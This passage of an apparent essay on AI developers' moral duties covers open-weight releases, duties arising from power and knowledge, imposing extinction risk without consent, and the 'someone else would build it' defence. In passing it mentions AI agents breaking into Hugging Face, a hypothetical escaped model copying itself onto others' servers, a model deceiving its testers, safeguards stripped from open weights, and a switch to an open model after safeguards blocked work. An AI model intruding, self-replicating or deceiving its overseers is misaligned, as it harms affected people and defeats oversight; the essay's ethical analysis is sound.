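Most of these remedies assume that the developer still controls the model. But some developers publish their model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that anyone with suitable hardware can use to run the model. These developers can't see what people do with their copies or make them install a repair, and users can remove the model's safeguards. Mel could have telephoned his neighbour, but these developers may not even know who has the weights.

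Such a company can't excuse itself after release by saying that nobody has to do the impossible, because people can't escape a duty by making themselves unable to perform it. If the poisoner had thrown away her telephone in the morning so that nobody could expect her to ring in the afternoon, her inability to warn the man would be no excuse. A developer that knows it will be unable to monitor, repair or recall a model therefore has to do more before publishing it. It should test what the model can do with its safeguards removed, and assume that some users will add their own tools and training. It could also run the model on its own computers for several months, where it can still correct mistakes, before deciding whether to publish.

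Publishing a model's weights prevents a few companies from deciding who may use a powerful technology, and it also helps defenders. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face tried to investigate with one of Anthropic's models. It turned to an open-weight model when the safeguards on Anthropic's model blocked the work. These benefits may easily justify publishing a model that can't do much damage. They are a much weaker reason to publish one that could help a novice start a pandemic, because the developer could give vetted defenders access without giving everyone a permanent copy.

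If the developer publishes the weights and discovers the danger later, it still has to take down the copy on its own website, warn people and refrain from publishing a stronger version. It should also spend heavily on protection, such as detecting new diseases early and stockpiling protective equipment, because it can't recall the copies others have already downloaded.

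## Power and knowledge as sources of duty

Whoever creates a danger cannot always stop it. A developer that has published a model's weights cannot recall them, but a government may still be able to prepare for the attacks they make possible. Perhaps whoever is best able to prevent a disaster has a duty to do so, even if someone else caused it. Frontier AI developers would then have duties because of what they know and can do, whether or not they hold a recognised role.

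In the early 1600s the Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London, developed obstetric forceps, which could save mothers and babies in difficult births. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026) recounts how the family kept the instrument secret for more than three generations to protect its business. Other doctors adopted forceps only after Jan Palfijn, who had invented a similar device, demonstrated it publicly in 1723. It is hard to deny that the Chamberlens should have shared the forceps, even though they had not caused the difficult births. They knew how to prevent many deaths, almost nobody else did, and sharing would have cost them only some income.

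### Jonas on technological power

The philosopher Hans Jonas thought that responsibility grows with power. In *Technology and Responsibility* (1972), he argued that older ethics assumed the effects of an act stay close to it. A farmer with a plough could not damage the earth as a whole, and nobody blamed people for the remote effects of well-meant acts. Modern technology has effects that spread across the world, accumulate and may be irreversible. Jonas concluded that because human power now extends to people not yet born, human responsibility does too.

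Jonas concluded from this that people who act on such a scale have a duty to learn as much about the consequences as their power demands. They will never fully succeed, because the ability to build exceeds the ability to predict, so he added that ignorance of the ultimate effects is itself a reason for restraint. If nobody can fully describe how a frontier model behaves, as Pachocki writes, its developer should, on Jonas's view, be slower to build a stronger one.

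Jonas thought that existing moral theories could not explain why humanity must survive. Kant's test permits a principle if everyone could act on it without contradiction, and there is no contradiction in a generation living well and letting humanity end. Jonas therefore proposed a separate command: "Do not compromise the conditions for an indefinite continuation of humanity on earth." He addressed it to public policy because he thought private conduct could not have effects on that scale. That reason would not apply to a private frontier AI company whose decisions could end humanity.

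The justification for this command is the weakest part of Jonas's argument. He admitted in 1972 that he was stuck, and later looked for a foundation in nature in *The Imperative of Responsibility*. As Daniel Chernilo explains in *Responsibility*, his 2017 chapter on Jonas, Jonas argued that because every living thing strives to go on living, its existence is objectively good. Humans can take responsibility for protecting life, and for Jonas that ability is enough to make them responsible. His model is parents' care for a child, who can give nothing in return.

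Chernilo finds something naive and even troubling in this direct appeal to nature. The bacteria that cause plague also go on living if they can, and nobody owes them help. The parent is an awkward model too, because a neighbour who could feed the baby equally well doesn't acquire a parent's duties. But AI developers can have a duty to prevent extinction even if Jonas's metaphysics fails, because a catastrophe in the next decade would kill people alive now, who have an ordinary claim not to be killed. Jonas's argument matters for the further loss of everyone who would have lived later.

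Power in this sense differs from Hart's capacity responsibility, although writers often call both "capacity". An engineer in a prison cell may have all the capacity Hart's sense requires, but she has no power to close a dam's gates, and so no duty to close them.

### What developers alone know and can do

A frontier developer has its model's weights and training records. It can read the model's written reasoning and run the model without safeguards to find out what someone who removed them could do. Outsiders can do these things only as far as the developer allows, unless it publishes the weights. The developer's knowledge is imperfect, but it usually knows more about the model, and knows it earlier, than anyone else.

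If a test shows the week before release that an AI model could help a novice make a pathogen, its developer can postpone the release immediately. A government would first have to learn of the result, then find a legal power to intervene. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, argue that measures such as securing a model's weights and filtering its outputs can reduce many risks at once. For the most severe harms, action by the businesses and people who use the model would come too late or be too small.

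A developer that delays release bears the losses itself, while most of the safety benefit goes to other people. Developers are therefore likely to delay too little, but this does not show that doing so is permissible. The Chamberlen family also had a commercial reason for keeping its obstetric forceps secret, and that did not make the secrecy permissible. A developer's advantage in power and knowledge is greatest before release, particularly if it intends to publish the weights, so a duty based on that advantage is most demanding then.

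### When several parties could act

David Miller's *Distributing Responsibilities* (2001) addresses how to assign such duties when several parties could act. Miller, a political theorist, defines remedial responsibility as a special obligation to put a bad situation right, which not everybody shares equally. He is mainly concerned with which nations should relieve poverty and suffering elsewhere. He starts from the people in need, arguing that if it is unacceptable to leave them as they are, somebody must be responsible for helping them. He then looks for connections that identify who that is.

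A party may be connected to the victims because it caused their situation, is morally to blame for it, or is responsible for it as an outcome of its own acts. It may also have benefited from their situation, belong to the same community, or simply be able to help. None of these connections always outweighs the others. In *Remedial Responsibilities Beyond Nations*, Brooks quotes Miller's remark that "there is no algorithm" for settling conflicts between them, so people must rely on their intuitions about which matters most.

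With AI, the connections often lead to the same party, so there is little to weigh. Suppose a model escapes and starts copying itself onto other people's servers. Its developer built it, earned money from it and probably knows best how to stop it. The connections conflict if the developer has gone bankrupt and only a rival has the staff and computing power to contain the model. They also conflict for the farmer in Bolivia, because her own government is part of her community but has no way to inspect a model in San Francisco.

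Brooks, in *Cosmopolitanism and Distributing Responsibilities*, objects that Miller's theory may let states escape responsibility for remedying suffering that they caused and are to blame for. The objection is less serious if we separate the duty to stop a harm from the duty to pay for it. The rival should contain the escaped model now because people are in danger, and it can claim its costs from whatever the bankrupt developer has left.

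Miller's theory can apply to extinction only if we count exposure to a serious danger as a bad situation in itself. The theory assigns responsibility for people who are already in need, and after an extinction there would be nobody left to help. This adjustment seems reasonable, since people who live below a cracked dam need help before it breaks.

### What AI experts think

Saeri and colleagues asked 272 experts from 37 countries who is responsible for addressing 24 risks from AI. They used the Delphi method, in which experts give ratings anonymously, see the group's ratings and reasons, and may then revise their own. The study ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them. To qualify, an expert needed at least two years of relevant work or three substantive contributions to research on AI risk or governance. Experts rated seven kinds of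 actor from 1 (not at all responsible) to 5 (primarily responsible), and only for the risks they knew about.

Developers of general-purpose AI received a median rating of 4 or 5 for nearly every risk. "Governance actors" (governments, regulators and standards bodies) did too for most risks. Members of the public and others whom AI affects indirectly mostly received 2 or 3, although the experts considered them among the most vulnerable. Infrastructure providers, who supply computing power or data, scored lower than developers, and the experts disagreed about them. On the risk of discrimination, one expert could not see how to hold a provider responsible without sacrificing privacy. Another thought providers were highly responsible because they control which models and checking tools their customers can get.

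The same experts put the chance of a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities by 2030 at 21.5 percent if companies and governments carried on as they were, and at about 12 percent with pragmatic, cost-effective precautions. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. If these estimates are even roughly right, those with the power to take such precautions could prevent a great deal of harm.

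These figures measure the opinions of a panel of AI risk specialists, some of whom had nominated themselves. Seventy-nine percent of the panelists came from Europe or North America, and only nine said they worked at a frontier AI company. Even if every expert gave the same answer, a moral question would remain open.

Saeri and colleagues, who cite Hart and Vincent, also combined three things in their definition of responsibility: obligation (how far an actor should lead efforts to address a risk), capability (whether it has the skills and resources) and causal influence (how far it contributes to the harm). They did not ask for separate ratings, so one expert might have given developers a 5 because they build the models, and another because they can fix them. The scores are good evidence that specialists expect developers to act, but we can't determine from them whether the duty comes from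 power or from having created the danger.

### Governments and chipmakers

The high rating for governments supports the objection that a duty based on power doesn't single out developers. A government can ban a model, and a chipmaker can refuse to sell the chips needed to train one. If power creates duties, governments and chipmakers must have them too.

The fact that others also have power doesn't excuse developers. If a passenger collapses on a plane with two doctors aboard, neither may stay seated merely because the other is there. But parties with different powers have different duties. A chipmaker can vet its customers, but it can't tell from an order for chips whether the buyer's next model will be able to design a virus. A government can set and enforce rules, but it depends on developers for much of what it knows about their models. So developers have to test, report and, if necessary,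 wait. Cane argues that governments' responsibility also rests on public authority, which companies lack.

A developer may have to do more if governments do too little. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh describe a common view of human rights in which states have the first duty to protect people, but when states fail, that duty may pass to whoever can fulfil it. If legislators have set no limit on a dangerous capability, the developer cannot wait for them to act before setting a safe limit itself.

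### A debt to shared knowledge

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, who work at Google DeepMind but write in their own names, also offer a ground for duty that depends on more than power. Their main claim is that everyone is entitled to benefit materially from advanced technology. One of their arguments starts from the fact that nobody invents such technology alone. AI developers depend on centuries of mathematics and on the work of teachers, miners and taxpayers around the world. Science, they argue, is a shared practice with common ends, and people who take from it should give something back.

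The philosopher Robert Nozick argued that people who passively receive a public good don't normally have to pay for it. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that AI developers are far from passive, because they train models on public knowledge on an industrial scale and sell the results. Developers might also object that they never chose to join the practice, because it existed before they were born. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer that fairness can require a contribution from those who take part and benefit, even without their explicit consent. They conclude that developing advanced technology creates "special responsibilities" for technologists. They count as technologists both the organisations that build a technology and the investors and policymakers with authority over it.

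This would be a special obligation, because a stranger who woke up in control of a developer's models would not have benefited from the practice and so would not owe it. But it is mainly an obligation to share gains, and Gabriel and Kasirzadeh mostly set aside the control of risks. Their argument could be extended to forbid people from endangering human life with what they took from a practice meant to improve it, but this adds little, because endangering everyone would be just as wrong for someone who had worked out all the science alone. The inventor of a better battery also owes a debt to shared knowledge, so the debt is not specific to dangerous inventions. It fits better with the idea that those who take the profits of a risky activity should bear its costs.

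Gabriel and Kasirzadeh give little support to a company that might cite its duty to spread benefits as a reason to release a model sooner. They accept restrictions on sharing knowledge that could do great harm, and suggest that developers could instead provide tools or services that deliver the benefits without the danger.

### Whether the duty is special at all

In 1813 a visitor to the Chamberlens' old house noticed a trapdoor in the floor and found the forceps underneath. If she had found them in 1650 and understood what they were for, she would have had the same duty to share them as the Chamberlens did, though she had invented nothing. The Chamberlens were therefore wrong to keep the forceps secret even if they had no special obligation as inventors. They broke the duty everyone has to help when helping is easy, and their secret put them in an unusual position to fulfil it.

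The same is true of a stranger with OpenAI's knowledge and control of its models, so power and knowledge don't create a new duty. Miller would still call the resulting duty a special obligation because it falls on some parties more than others, but he is only using the term differently.

A sceptic could go further and say that developers have no special obligations, only the same duty of care as everyone else, applied in very unusual circumstances. This view is simpler because it doesn't have to explain which past acts create new duties. It also supports most of what people want from AI companies, so a legislator deciding whether to require safety tests can ignore the dispute.

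The difference would matter if a company handed a dangerous model and all its records to a government agency and kept no copy. If the company's duty rested only on what it knew and could do, most of that duty would pass to the agency, and the company could switch to selling something harmless. If the duty also rests on having created the danger, the company may have to lend the agency its engineers for years and help pay for containment, even if nobody would demand as much of an equally skilled outsider. The second answer seems right, which suggests that the sceptic has left something out.

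The dispute also affects blame. If the sceptic is right, a developer that ignores a warning deserves no more blame than that stranger would for ignoring it, though both could still deserve a great deal.

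## Exposing everyone to a risk of extinction without their consent

Even if a developer tests its model thoroughly, guards it well and warns people promptly, there might still be some chance that the model would kill everyone. The duties discussed so far do not settle whether the developer may go ahead. That depends on when anyone may impose a risk on other people, that is, expose them to a chance of harm, whether or not the harm occurs.

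Imagine you are in a taxi with your two closest relatives when a bridge ahead starts to lift for a ship. The driver suggests jumping the gap, which would save five minutes but has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in the car. You would say no. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) compares the driver with Altman, who was then about to decide whether OpenAI should release GPT-5. Häggström notes that nobody knew the probability of catastrophe in Altman's case, that the possible benefits and harms were both far larger, and that the driver at least asked his passengers. He thinks each difference gives Altman more reason for restraint than the driver has.

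The size of the stakes does not clearly support that conclusion. If one of your relatives were bleeding to death and the hospital were across the canal, you might tell the driver to jump. The example shows that it is wrong to risk people's lives for a trivial gain, but defenders of AI companies think the gain from AI is enormous.

The fact that humanity survived OpenAI's release of GPT-5 in August 2025 does not show that the release was permissible. Similarly, Hart's drunken captain would have had no excuse for his drinking even if fine weather had kept his ship safe.

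### Neither banning risk nor adding it up

Every driver slightly increases the chance that a pedestrian will die. If people had an absolute right not to be exposed to risk, driving would be wrong, and so would most of what people do in a city. The obvious alternative is to maximise expected value, which means multiplying each possible benefit and harm by its probability, adding up the results and choosing the act with the best total. This approach permits driving, but also sacrificing a few people for the sake of the rest.

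In an example from Hansson's *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004), gas is leaking in a chemical factory and only one repairman can fix it. If the managers send him in, he has a 90 percent chance of dying. If they let the gas out instead, each of 10,000 neighbours has a one in a thousand chance of dying, so ten would die on average. To maximise expected value, the managers must send him in. Hansson thinks a rational manager could refuse to send him because it would be unfair to him.

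The usual argument for maximizing expected value is that it gives the best results in the long run. If compulsory seat belts cut a region's expected deaths from 400 a year to 300, they will almost certainly save about 100 lives, because chance variation averages out over many accidents. Hansson points out that it does not average out for a nuclear war. The same is true of extinction, since nobody would be left to try again. It then seems reasonable to take extra care to avoid large disasters, but doing so is inconsistent with maximizing expected value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) explains that, under this rule, it would be wrong to prefer a 1 in 1,000 chance of one death to a 1 in 100,000 chance of fifty deaths, because the larger disaster has half as many expected deaths.

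Defenders of rights face a different problem, raised by Robert Nozick, of how small a chance of violating someone's rights is itself a violation. They could set a cut-off and ignore smaller chances, but Nozick saw that if stealing even a penny violates someone's rights, no harm is too small to count, which leaves no principled way to decide which probabilities are too small. Anyone who sets a cut-off must appeal to something else, such as how much good the risky activity does. This is a serious difficulty when judging drivers, who impose small risks, but it matters less for a developer that thinks it has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone, because no plausible cut-off is that high.

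Contractualists hold that a principle must be justifiable to each person who must live with it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on contractualism gives the example of Bob, who lives in a large city and benefits from cars every day until a careful driver accidentally kills him. In hindsight, his life would have gone better if nobody had driven, and his loss is worse than the inconvenience anyone else would have suffered. But before the accident, he had good reason to accept a tiny risk in return for almost certain benefits. Most contractualists now give at least some weight to how the risk looked beforehand, which lets them permit driving. Critics object that this could also justify sacrificing an identifiable victim, such as a pedestrian whom a speeding ambulance could avoid only by braking. Extinction doesn't raise that difficulty, because everyone would die together.

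Looking ahead is less helpful when the person at risk gets nothing in return. Jeb, an Amish farmer who rejects modern technology, lives under a flight path and dies when debris falls from a plane. He could reasonably have objected to the risk in advance. The encyclopedia suggests replying that Jeb does benefit from living in a society where everyone can pursue their own goals, even if some of those pursuits impose small risks on others. The farmer in Bolivia might accept small risks from AI for the same reason. But a 10 percent chance of killing her isn't small, and extinction would also destroy the society that was supposed to make the risk worthwhile.

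Hansson starts with a right not to be exposed to risk and asks what can override it. A greater benefit to somebody else isn't enough, because that would permit sending in the repairman. Requiring a greater benefit to the person at risk is too strict, because it would rule out a stranger's driving, which puts me at risk and does nothing for me. But if I may drive too, I can benefit from the whole arrangement. People also exchange different kinds of risk. I may live near a factory whose product I never use, while someone who does use it lives near the factory that makes mine. Hansson therefore proposes that nobody should be exposed to a risk unless it is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. He includes fairness because otherwise one class could do all the dangerous work and be only slightly better off than it would be outside society.

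It is hard to show that frontier AI meets this standard. The farmer in Bolivia doesn't expose AI companies to any comparable danger. She may eventually get better medicine, but nobody has guaranteed her a fair share of the gains. To satisfy Hansson, a company would have to justify exposing her in particular, not just show that the total benefits to the world exceed the total risks.

### How small the risk would have to be

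Some risks of extinction are too small to matter. Häggström observes that even crossing a street has some chance of setting off a global catastrophe, since a wrong turn in Sarajevo in 1914 helped start a world war. A one-in-a-million chance of extinction is harder to dismiss, because with eight billion people it amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, which Häggström calls "an awful lot of corpses to build a single technical product on".

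Häggström gives this sum serious weight but does not treat it as decisive. Decision theorists disagree about whether to multiply tiny probabilities by enormous losses or gains, as Pascal did when he argued that even a small chance of eternal happiness makes it rational to believe in God. This problem grows if the sum includes future generations. The philosopher Nick Bostrom conservatively estimated that there could be 10¹⁶ future humans, which turns a one in a million risk of extinction into 10 billion expected deaths. On some of his larger estimates, even crossing the street would be unacceptable. Häggström now regards future generations as an impractical detour, since AI might kill people who are already alive.

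The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has suggested a much higher limit. In *Should GPT exist?*, he defines a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He wrote in February 2023, while working on safety at OpenAI, that his own might be as high as 2 percent. The bargain he describes is for knowledge, such as the true quantum theory of gravity. Häggström instead gives Aaronson's reason as the hope that AI will save people from other dangers, which Aaronson also expresses.

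Some readers mistook the 2 percent for an estimate of the danger. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, Aaronson corrected them and gave a separate estimate, also about 2 percent, of the chance that the AI race would play a central part in human extinction. He thought the race was at least as likely to play a central part in saving humanity.

Curiosity is a weak reason for risking other people's lives. Aaronson may be willing to risk his own life to learn how gravity works, but a 2 percent risk to everyone means 160 million expected deaths, mostly of people who never agreed to that risk. His 2 percent limit is also high by the usual standards of safety. Hansson reports that most proposals for the level at which a risk of death becomes a concern are one in 100,000 or one in a million, and that it is hard to find any above one in 10,000. Aaronson's limit is 200 times that last figure. The comparison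 is imperfect, because these proposals set the level below which a risk is too small to worry about, and people may accept larger risks for a large enough benefit.

Aaronson's limit cannot sensibly apply to each new model separately, as Häggström warns. If every release independently has a 2 percent chance of causing extinction, the chance of surviving *n* releases is 0.98ⁿ. Extinction becomes more likely than not at the 35th release, when the chance of survival falls to 49.3 percent. Keeping the total risk over 35 releases to 2 percent would require limiting the risk from each to about 0.06 percent, or one in 1,700.

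*On extinction risk over time and AI* compares taking repeated extinction risks to playing Russian roulette a hundred times for a million dollars a round. The prize hardly matters, because the player will almost certainly die. The essay concludes that people must refuse now, since any reason for taking the risk once more will be just as good next time. One commenter replies that successful AI might make the world safe and so end the series. That could justify gambling on a system that would make the world safe, but it is a much weaker justification for dozens of commercial releases along the way.

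The risks from each release may not be independent either. If the only danger is a flaw that all models share, surviving ten releases is some evidence that the flaw is not fatal, and the total risk is lower than the formula implies. But this evidence is weak if each new model has new capabilities.

### What consent could mean

In medicine, informed consent gives each patient a veto over her own treatment. If everyone could veto any activity that put them at risk, one resident could stop all driving in a town, and her neighbours could stop her from heating her house with coal. Hansson calls this "a society of stalemates". According to Häggström, Hansson also thinks that anything less than a veto should not be called informed consent, because people could not opt out. Individual consent therefore can't be a condition for every large project.

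Some philosophers ask instead what people would agree to if they did not know what place they would have in society. John Rawls thought they would make the worst position as good as possible, while John Harsanyi thought they would maximise expected value. People as cautious as Rawls's choosers would probably refuse to risk extinction, whereas Harsanyi's might accept the risk if the benefits were large enough. So we can't use an imagined agreement to decide whether to take the risk until we have decided how cautious the people making it should be.

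Häggström thinks AI companies need collective consent, given through elections in which AI risk is a central issue that voters understand. Democracies accept risks on their citizens' behalf, as Canada's Parliament did when it restarted the reactor at Chalk River. But American voters can't consent for a farmer in Bolivia, so collective consent to a risk of extinction would require something like an international agreement. Some people would still be exposed against their will, but they would have had a say in whether to take the risk and on what terms.

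Aaronson answers the question of who gave OpenAI the right to release its models by asking who gave earlier entrepreneurs the right to release the printing press, electric power and cars. Nobody did, and people are mostly glad of the results. But legislators could regulate cars after seeing how they killed people, whereas no legislators would be left to regulate AI after it caused an extinction.

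Opinion polls are a poor substitute for consent. Häggström cites polls suggesting that a silent majority, at least in the West, wants to slow the race to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Such polls are evidence against a company's claim to public support, but they do not show what people would choose if they understood the odds and the possible benefits. One reader of Häggström's blog would accept a 1 percent risk of extinction for a 99 percent chance that everyone could live well for a thousand years, and doubts that voters would reject this trade in a referendum. Even if most people agreed to the risk, a poll would not authorise a company to proceed, because respondents are only giving an opinion.

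Without public consent, developers' own moral views matter more than they should. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) warns that people who want to maximise the total wellbeing of all sentient beings might risk human extinction for a future full of blissful AIs. It argues that this view is common inside AI companies, though some of its evidence is weak, such as who has married or lived with whom. But it is right that letting a few people with unusual values decide whether to take that risk would be undemocratic.

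### The case for going ahead

Refusing the risk also has a downside. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, argues that developing superintelligence is more like risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition than like Russian roulette. He considers only people who are already alive, all of whom will eventually die unless someone finds a way to prevent it. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström quotes Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day. Bostrom concludes that even high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting.

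Simple arithmetic shows how he could be right. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die each year, or 0.8 percent of everyone alive. If a successful superintelligence would prevent nearly all of these deaths, each year of delay would allow as many deaths, on average, as a 0.8 percent risk of extinction would cause, and taking a 2 percent risk now would be better than waiting three years for a perfectly safe system.

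The same arithmetic can also favour waiting. If two more years of safety research would cut the risk from 10 percent to 5 percent, about 124 million people would die during the delay, but the lower risk would save 400 million on average. On these assumptions, developers should keep waiting as long as each extra year lowers the risk by more than about 0.8 percentage points. Bostrom's models include progress in safety, and under many of their settings the best plan is to reach the capability quickly, then pause briefly before full deployment.

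The comparison with surgery also leaves out consent. A dying woman of eighty might choose a dangerous operation, while a healthy child could wait decades for a safer one, but superintelligence would expose both to the risk at the same time. In an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says that the paper's approach, which considers only existing people, is not the one he would endorse all things considered.

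AI could also make people much richer. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks when faster growth justifies a risk of extinction, and economic models give very different answers. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, a risk of a few percent can easily be a rational gamble for humanity, and selfish developers who value their own survival should accept even more. Faster, Please! describes work by economists that puts the acceptable risk below one in 100,000 if people are as risk-averse as research suggests. The answer depends largely on how quickly the benefit of extra wealth shrinks as people get richer. A second house adds less to someone's life than the first, so comfortable people have little reason to risk death for more growth. Cures and longer lives are a stronger reason, especially for people who are ill.

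AI might also prevent other catastrophes. Aaronson thought that nuclear war, climate change and other dangers gave the coming century far more than a 2 percent chance of existential catastrophe even without AI. *On extinction risk over time and AI* accepts that building AI would be reasonable if it lowered the overall risk. But one of the essay's commenters argues that these other dangers are very unlikely to kill literally everyone in the foreseeable future, even if they could set civilisation back by millennia. If so, AI could remove little extinction risk, and developers have time to make it safer first. Many developers would answer that their rivals will not wait, but that is a different defence from saying that the risk is worth taking.

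### When nobody knows the odds

Defenders can also reply that the probability is too uncertain to justify stopping. *AI might kill everyone* puts the chance of doom at a few percent and cites a philosopher who puts it at about 30 percent. One commenter puts the risk of human extinction over the next ten years at one in ten million, noting that a typical mammal species lasts about a million years. But how long other mammals last is weak evidence about a species trying to build something more intelligent than itself.

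When the stakes are high, uncertainty is a reason to be careful. Hansson imagines checking a revolver and concluding that it is empty. He would say he knows it isn't loaded, but he could still reasonably refuse to let someone point it at his head and pull the trigger. Similarly, the precautionary principle in European law lets authorities act against a danger that scientists have good reason to suspect but cannot yet prove. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) applies the principle to whether to build general AI at all, a question it argues comes before how to align it. The principle does not settle how burdensome the precautions should be, so it does not automatically require a ban.

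The same problem arose with the first nuclear explosion, the Trinity test of July 1945. Physicists checked beforehand whether it could ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Most thought it would not, and three of them studied the question more closely. Häggström quotes the end of their report, which finds ignition very unlikely but adds that the complexity of the argument and the lack of experiments make further work "highly desirable". The report is dated 1946, so the quotation is better evidence of doubts a year later than of what anyone heard before the test. The project still went ahead without asking the people it might have killed.

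The physicists were right about the atmosphere, but weapons designers later badly underestimated the yield of Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb tested at Bikini Atoll in 1954. They expected 6 megatons. According to Nielsen's *Which Future?* (2026), it yielded 15, and the unexpected fallout killed people and seriously irradiated more than a thousand. Experts' careful calculations can therefore be badly wrong even when they have a good theory of what they are building.

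AI developers have no comparable theory from which to calculate what a model will do. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it concluded in its technical report that the model was probably not yet able to copy itself and gather resources, but that fully understanding these risks would take further research. Häggström finds this eerily similar to the bomb report. He doubts that testing can settle whether a model is safe, because no set of tests covers every situation and a capable model might deceive its testers. Developers also have to run a model to test it, and it may already be dangerous by then, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed.

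Häggström argues that developers must therefore show that the risk is small before they deploy a model. This is a fair demand of companies that chose to create the risk. A company whose senior staff put the chance of killing everyone above 10 percent has not met it, and cannot excuse itself by saying that nobody knows the true figure.

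## The defence that someone else would build it anyway

A company that cannot show that its risk is small may still argue that stopping would not help, because its rivals would carry on and the farmer in Bolivia would be in just as much danger. This is the replaceability argument, the defence that an act makes no difference because someone else would have done it.

Sam Altman used this defence before OpenAI existed. In May 2015 he wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Dario Amodei and several colleagues later left OpenAI to found Anthropic. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic calls its position a bet that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers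 at the frontier.

Amodei gave the defence its strongest form in November 2026, when he explained how a careful company could leave the world safer than if it did not exist. Other developers can adopt the safety methods it publishes. They also have to match its practices to hire people who care about those practices, and its public analyses of risk help society oversee the industry. Amodei calls this a race to the top. If he is right, the company can offer some justification even to people who never agreed to the risk and will never use its products, because it has made each of them safer.

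The defence combines claims that need different evidence. A company may say that the danger would be the same without its work, that its work makes things better, or that it would lose a great deal by stopping and help nobody. The company's potential loss adds little to the defence by itself. There is little reason to ask a company to accept any loss if stopping would help nobody, but a company that is creating a risk of extinction has to accept more than a moderate loss if stopping would help.

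The company also cannot easily claim both that it makes no difference and that it makes things better. A company with enough influence to raise safety standards across the industry probably has enough to affect how fast the industry moves.

### Acts that do harm only together

Jonathan Glover's 1975 paper "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" examines the claim in its title. In his best-known example, a hundred armed bandits come to a village and each steals one villager's lunch. The next week, to avoid harming anyone noticeably, each bandit takes one bean from each of the hundred bowls, and the villagers again lose their whole lunch. Glover concludes that harms too small to notice still count, so each bandit has done his fraction of the damage.

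AI developers, however, usually argue that someone else would do everything they do. If a spare bandit were waiting to replace anyone who stayed at home, the villagers would go hungry either way. Glover judged acts mainly by their consequences. He thought an objection to joining in would then have to rest on side effects, such as the example it sets, or on a principle he took from the novelist Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn: evil may come into the world, but not through me. Glover was wary of making that principle absolute, because people could then let terrible things happen rather than do wrong themselves.

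Blame depends on more than whether the outcome would have been the same. A hired killer who accepts a contract because another killer would otherwise take it may have changed nothing for the victim, but he is just as willing to kill as the other killer.

Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), thought that an act can be wrong even if it makes no difference. Suppose X and Y shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him. He would still have died if only one of them had fired, but it would be absurd to conclude that neither did anything wrong. Parfit explains that each act belongs to a set of acts that together harm the man. The people who harm him are the smallest group who would have spared him if they had all acted differently. The word "smallest" excludes bystanders, because the man would also have lived if X, Y and an uninvolved person had all acted differently.

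Two companies that would each cause the same catastrophe in the same month are like two people who shoot the same victim at the same moment, when either shot alone would have killed. Both companies act wrongly, and if both know what they are risking, neither deserves less blame because of the other.

Another of Parfit's cases gives developers a better defence. X gives a man a poison that will soon kill him painfully. Y cannot save him, but can save someone else in a way that will also kill the poisoned man at once and painlessly. Parfit thinks Y should do it. X alone has harmed the man, because Y would not have acted this way if X had not poisoned him. A careful AI company sees itself as Y, making the best of a danger that its rivals have already created. But the comparison fails if the company would build the technology even if its rivals stopped, because it is then one of those creating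 the danger.

### George and the weapons laboratory

In 1973, Bernard Williams described a choice closer to a developer's. George has just earned a doctorate in chemistry and cannot find work. He has poor health and small children. An older chemist can get him a job researching chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. The older man points out that if George refuses, the job will go to someone without George's scruples, who will probably pursue the research with more zeal.

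A utilitarian, who judges acts by how much wellbeing they produce overall, would say that George should obviously accept. Williams thought this was far from obvious, and probably wrong. Accepting would require George to abandon convictions he has built his life around because of what another chemist would do. Williams argued that each of us is specially responsible for what we do ourselves. On this view, if George refuses and the other man makes a terrible weapon, the other man is to blame. A company that declined to build frontier AI could likewise say it was not to blame for what its rivals built.

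None of this shows that George must refuse. If he took the job and quietly held the research back, few people would blame him much. But his situation differs from an AI company's because the laboratory has only one vacancy, so George keeps the zealot out by filling it. When Anthropic began to train frontier models, it became an additional competitor, and OpenAI and Google went on training theirs.

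George's excuse would also look much worse if he became the laboratory's most productive chemist. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is winning the race that Amodei wants to slow, and is preparing to sell shares to the public while boasting of a potential $30 trillion market. Amodei's answer is that a leading company has more power to raise the others' standards. That may be true, but a company that takes the lead for this reason must also consider how its lead affects the speed of the race.

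### How the speed of the race changes the answer

Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone is 10 percent if a careful firm joins the race and 11 percent if it stays out. With eight billion people alive, joining would reduce expected deaths by 80 million. If these were the only effects, the firm would have a strong reason to join.

Now suppose the firm's arrival makes its rivals hurry, so powerful AI comes sooner and researchers have less time to make it safe. If the firm brings AI forward by *t* years, and each lost year adds 2 percentage points to the risk, the risk with the firm in the race is 10 + 2*t* percent.

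| How much sooner AI arrives if the firm joins | Risk if it joins | Risk if it stays out | Safer choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sooner | 10% | 11% | Join |
| 3 months | 10.5% | 11% | Join |
| 6 months | 11% | 11% | No difference |
| 1 year | 12% | 11% | Stay out |

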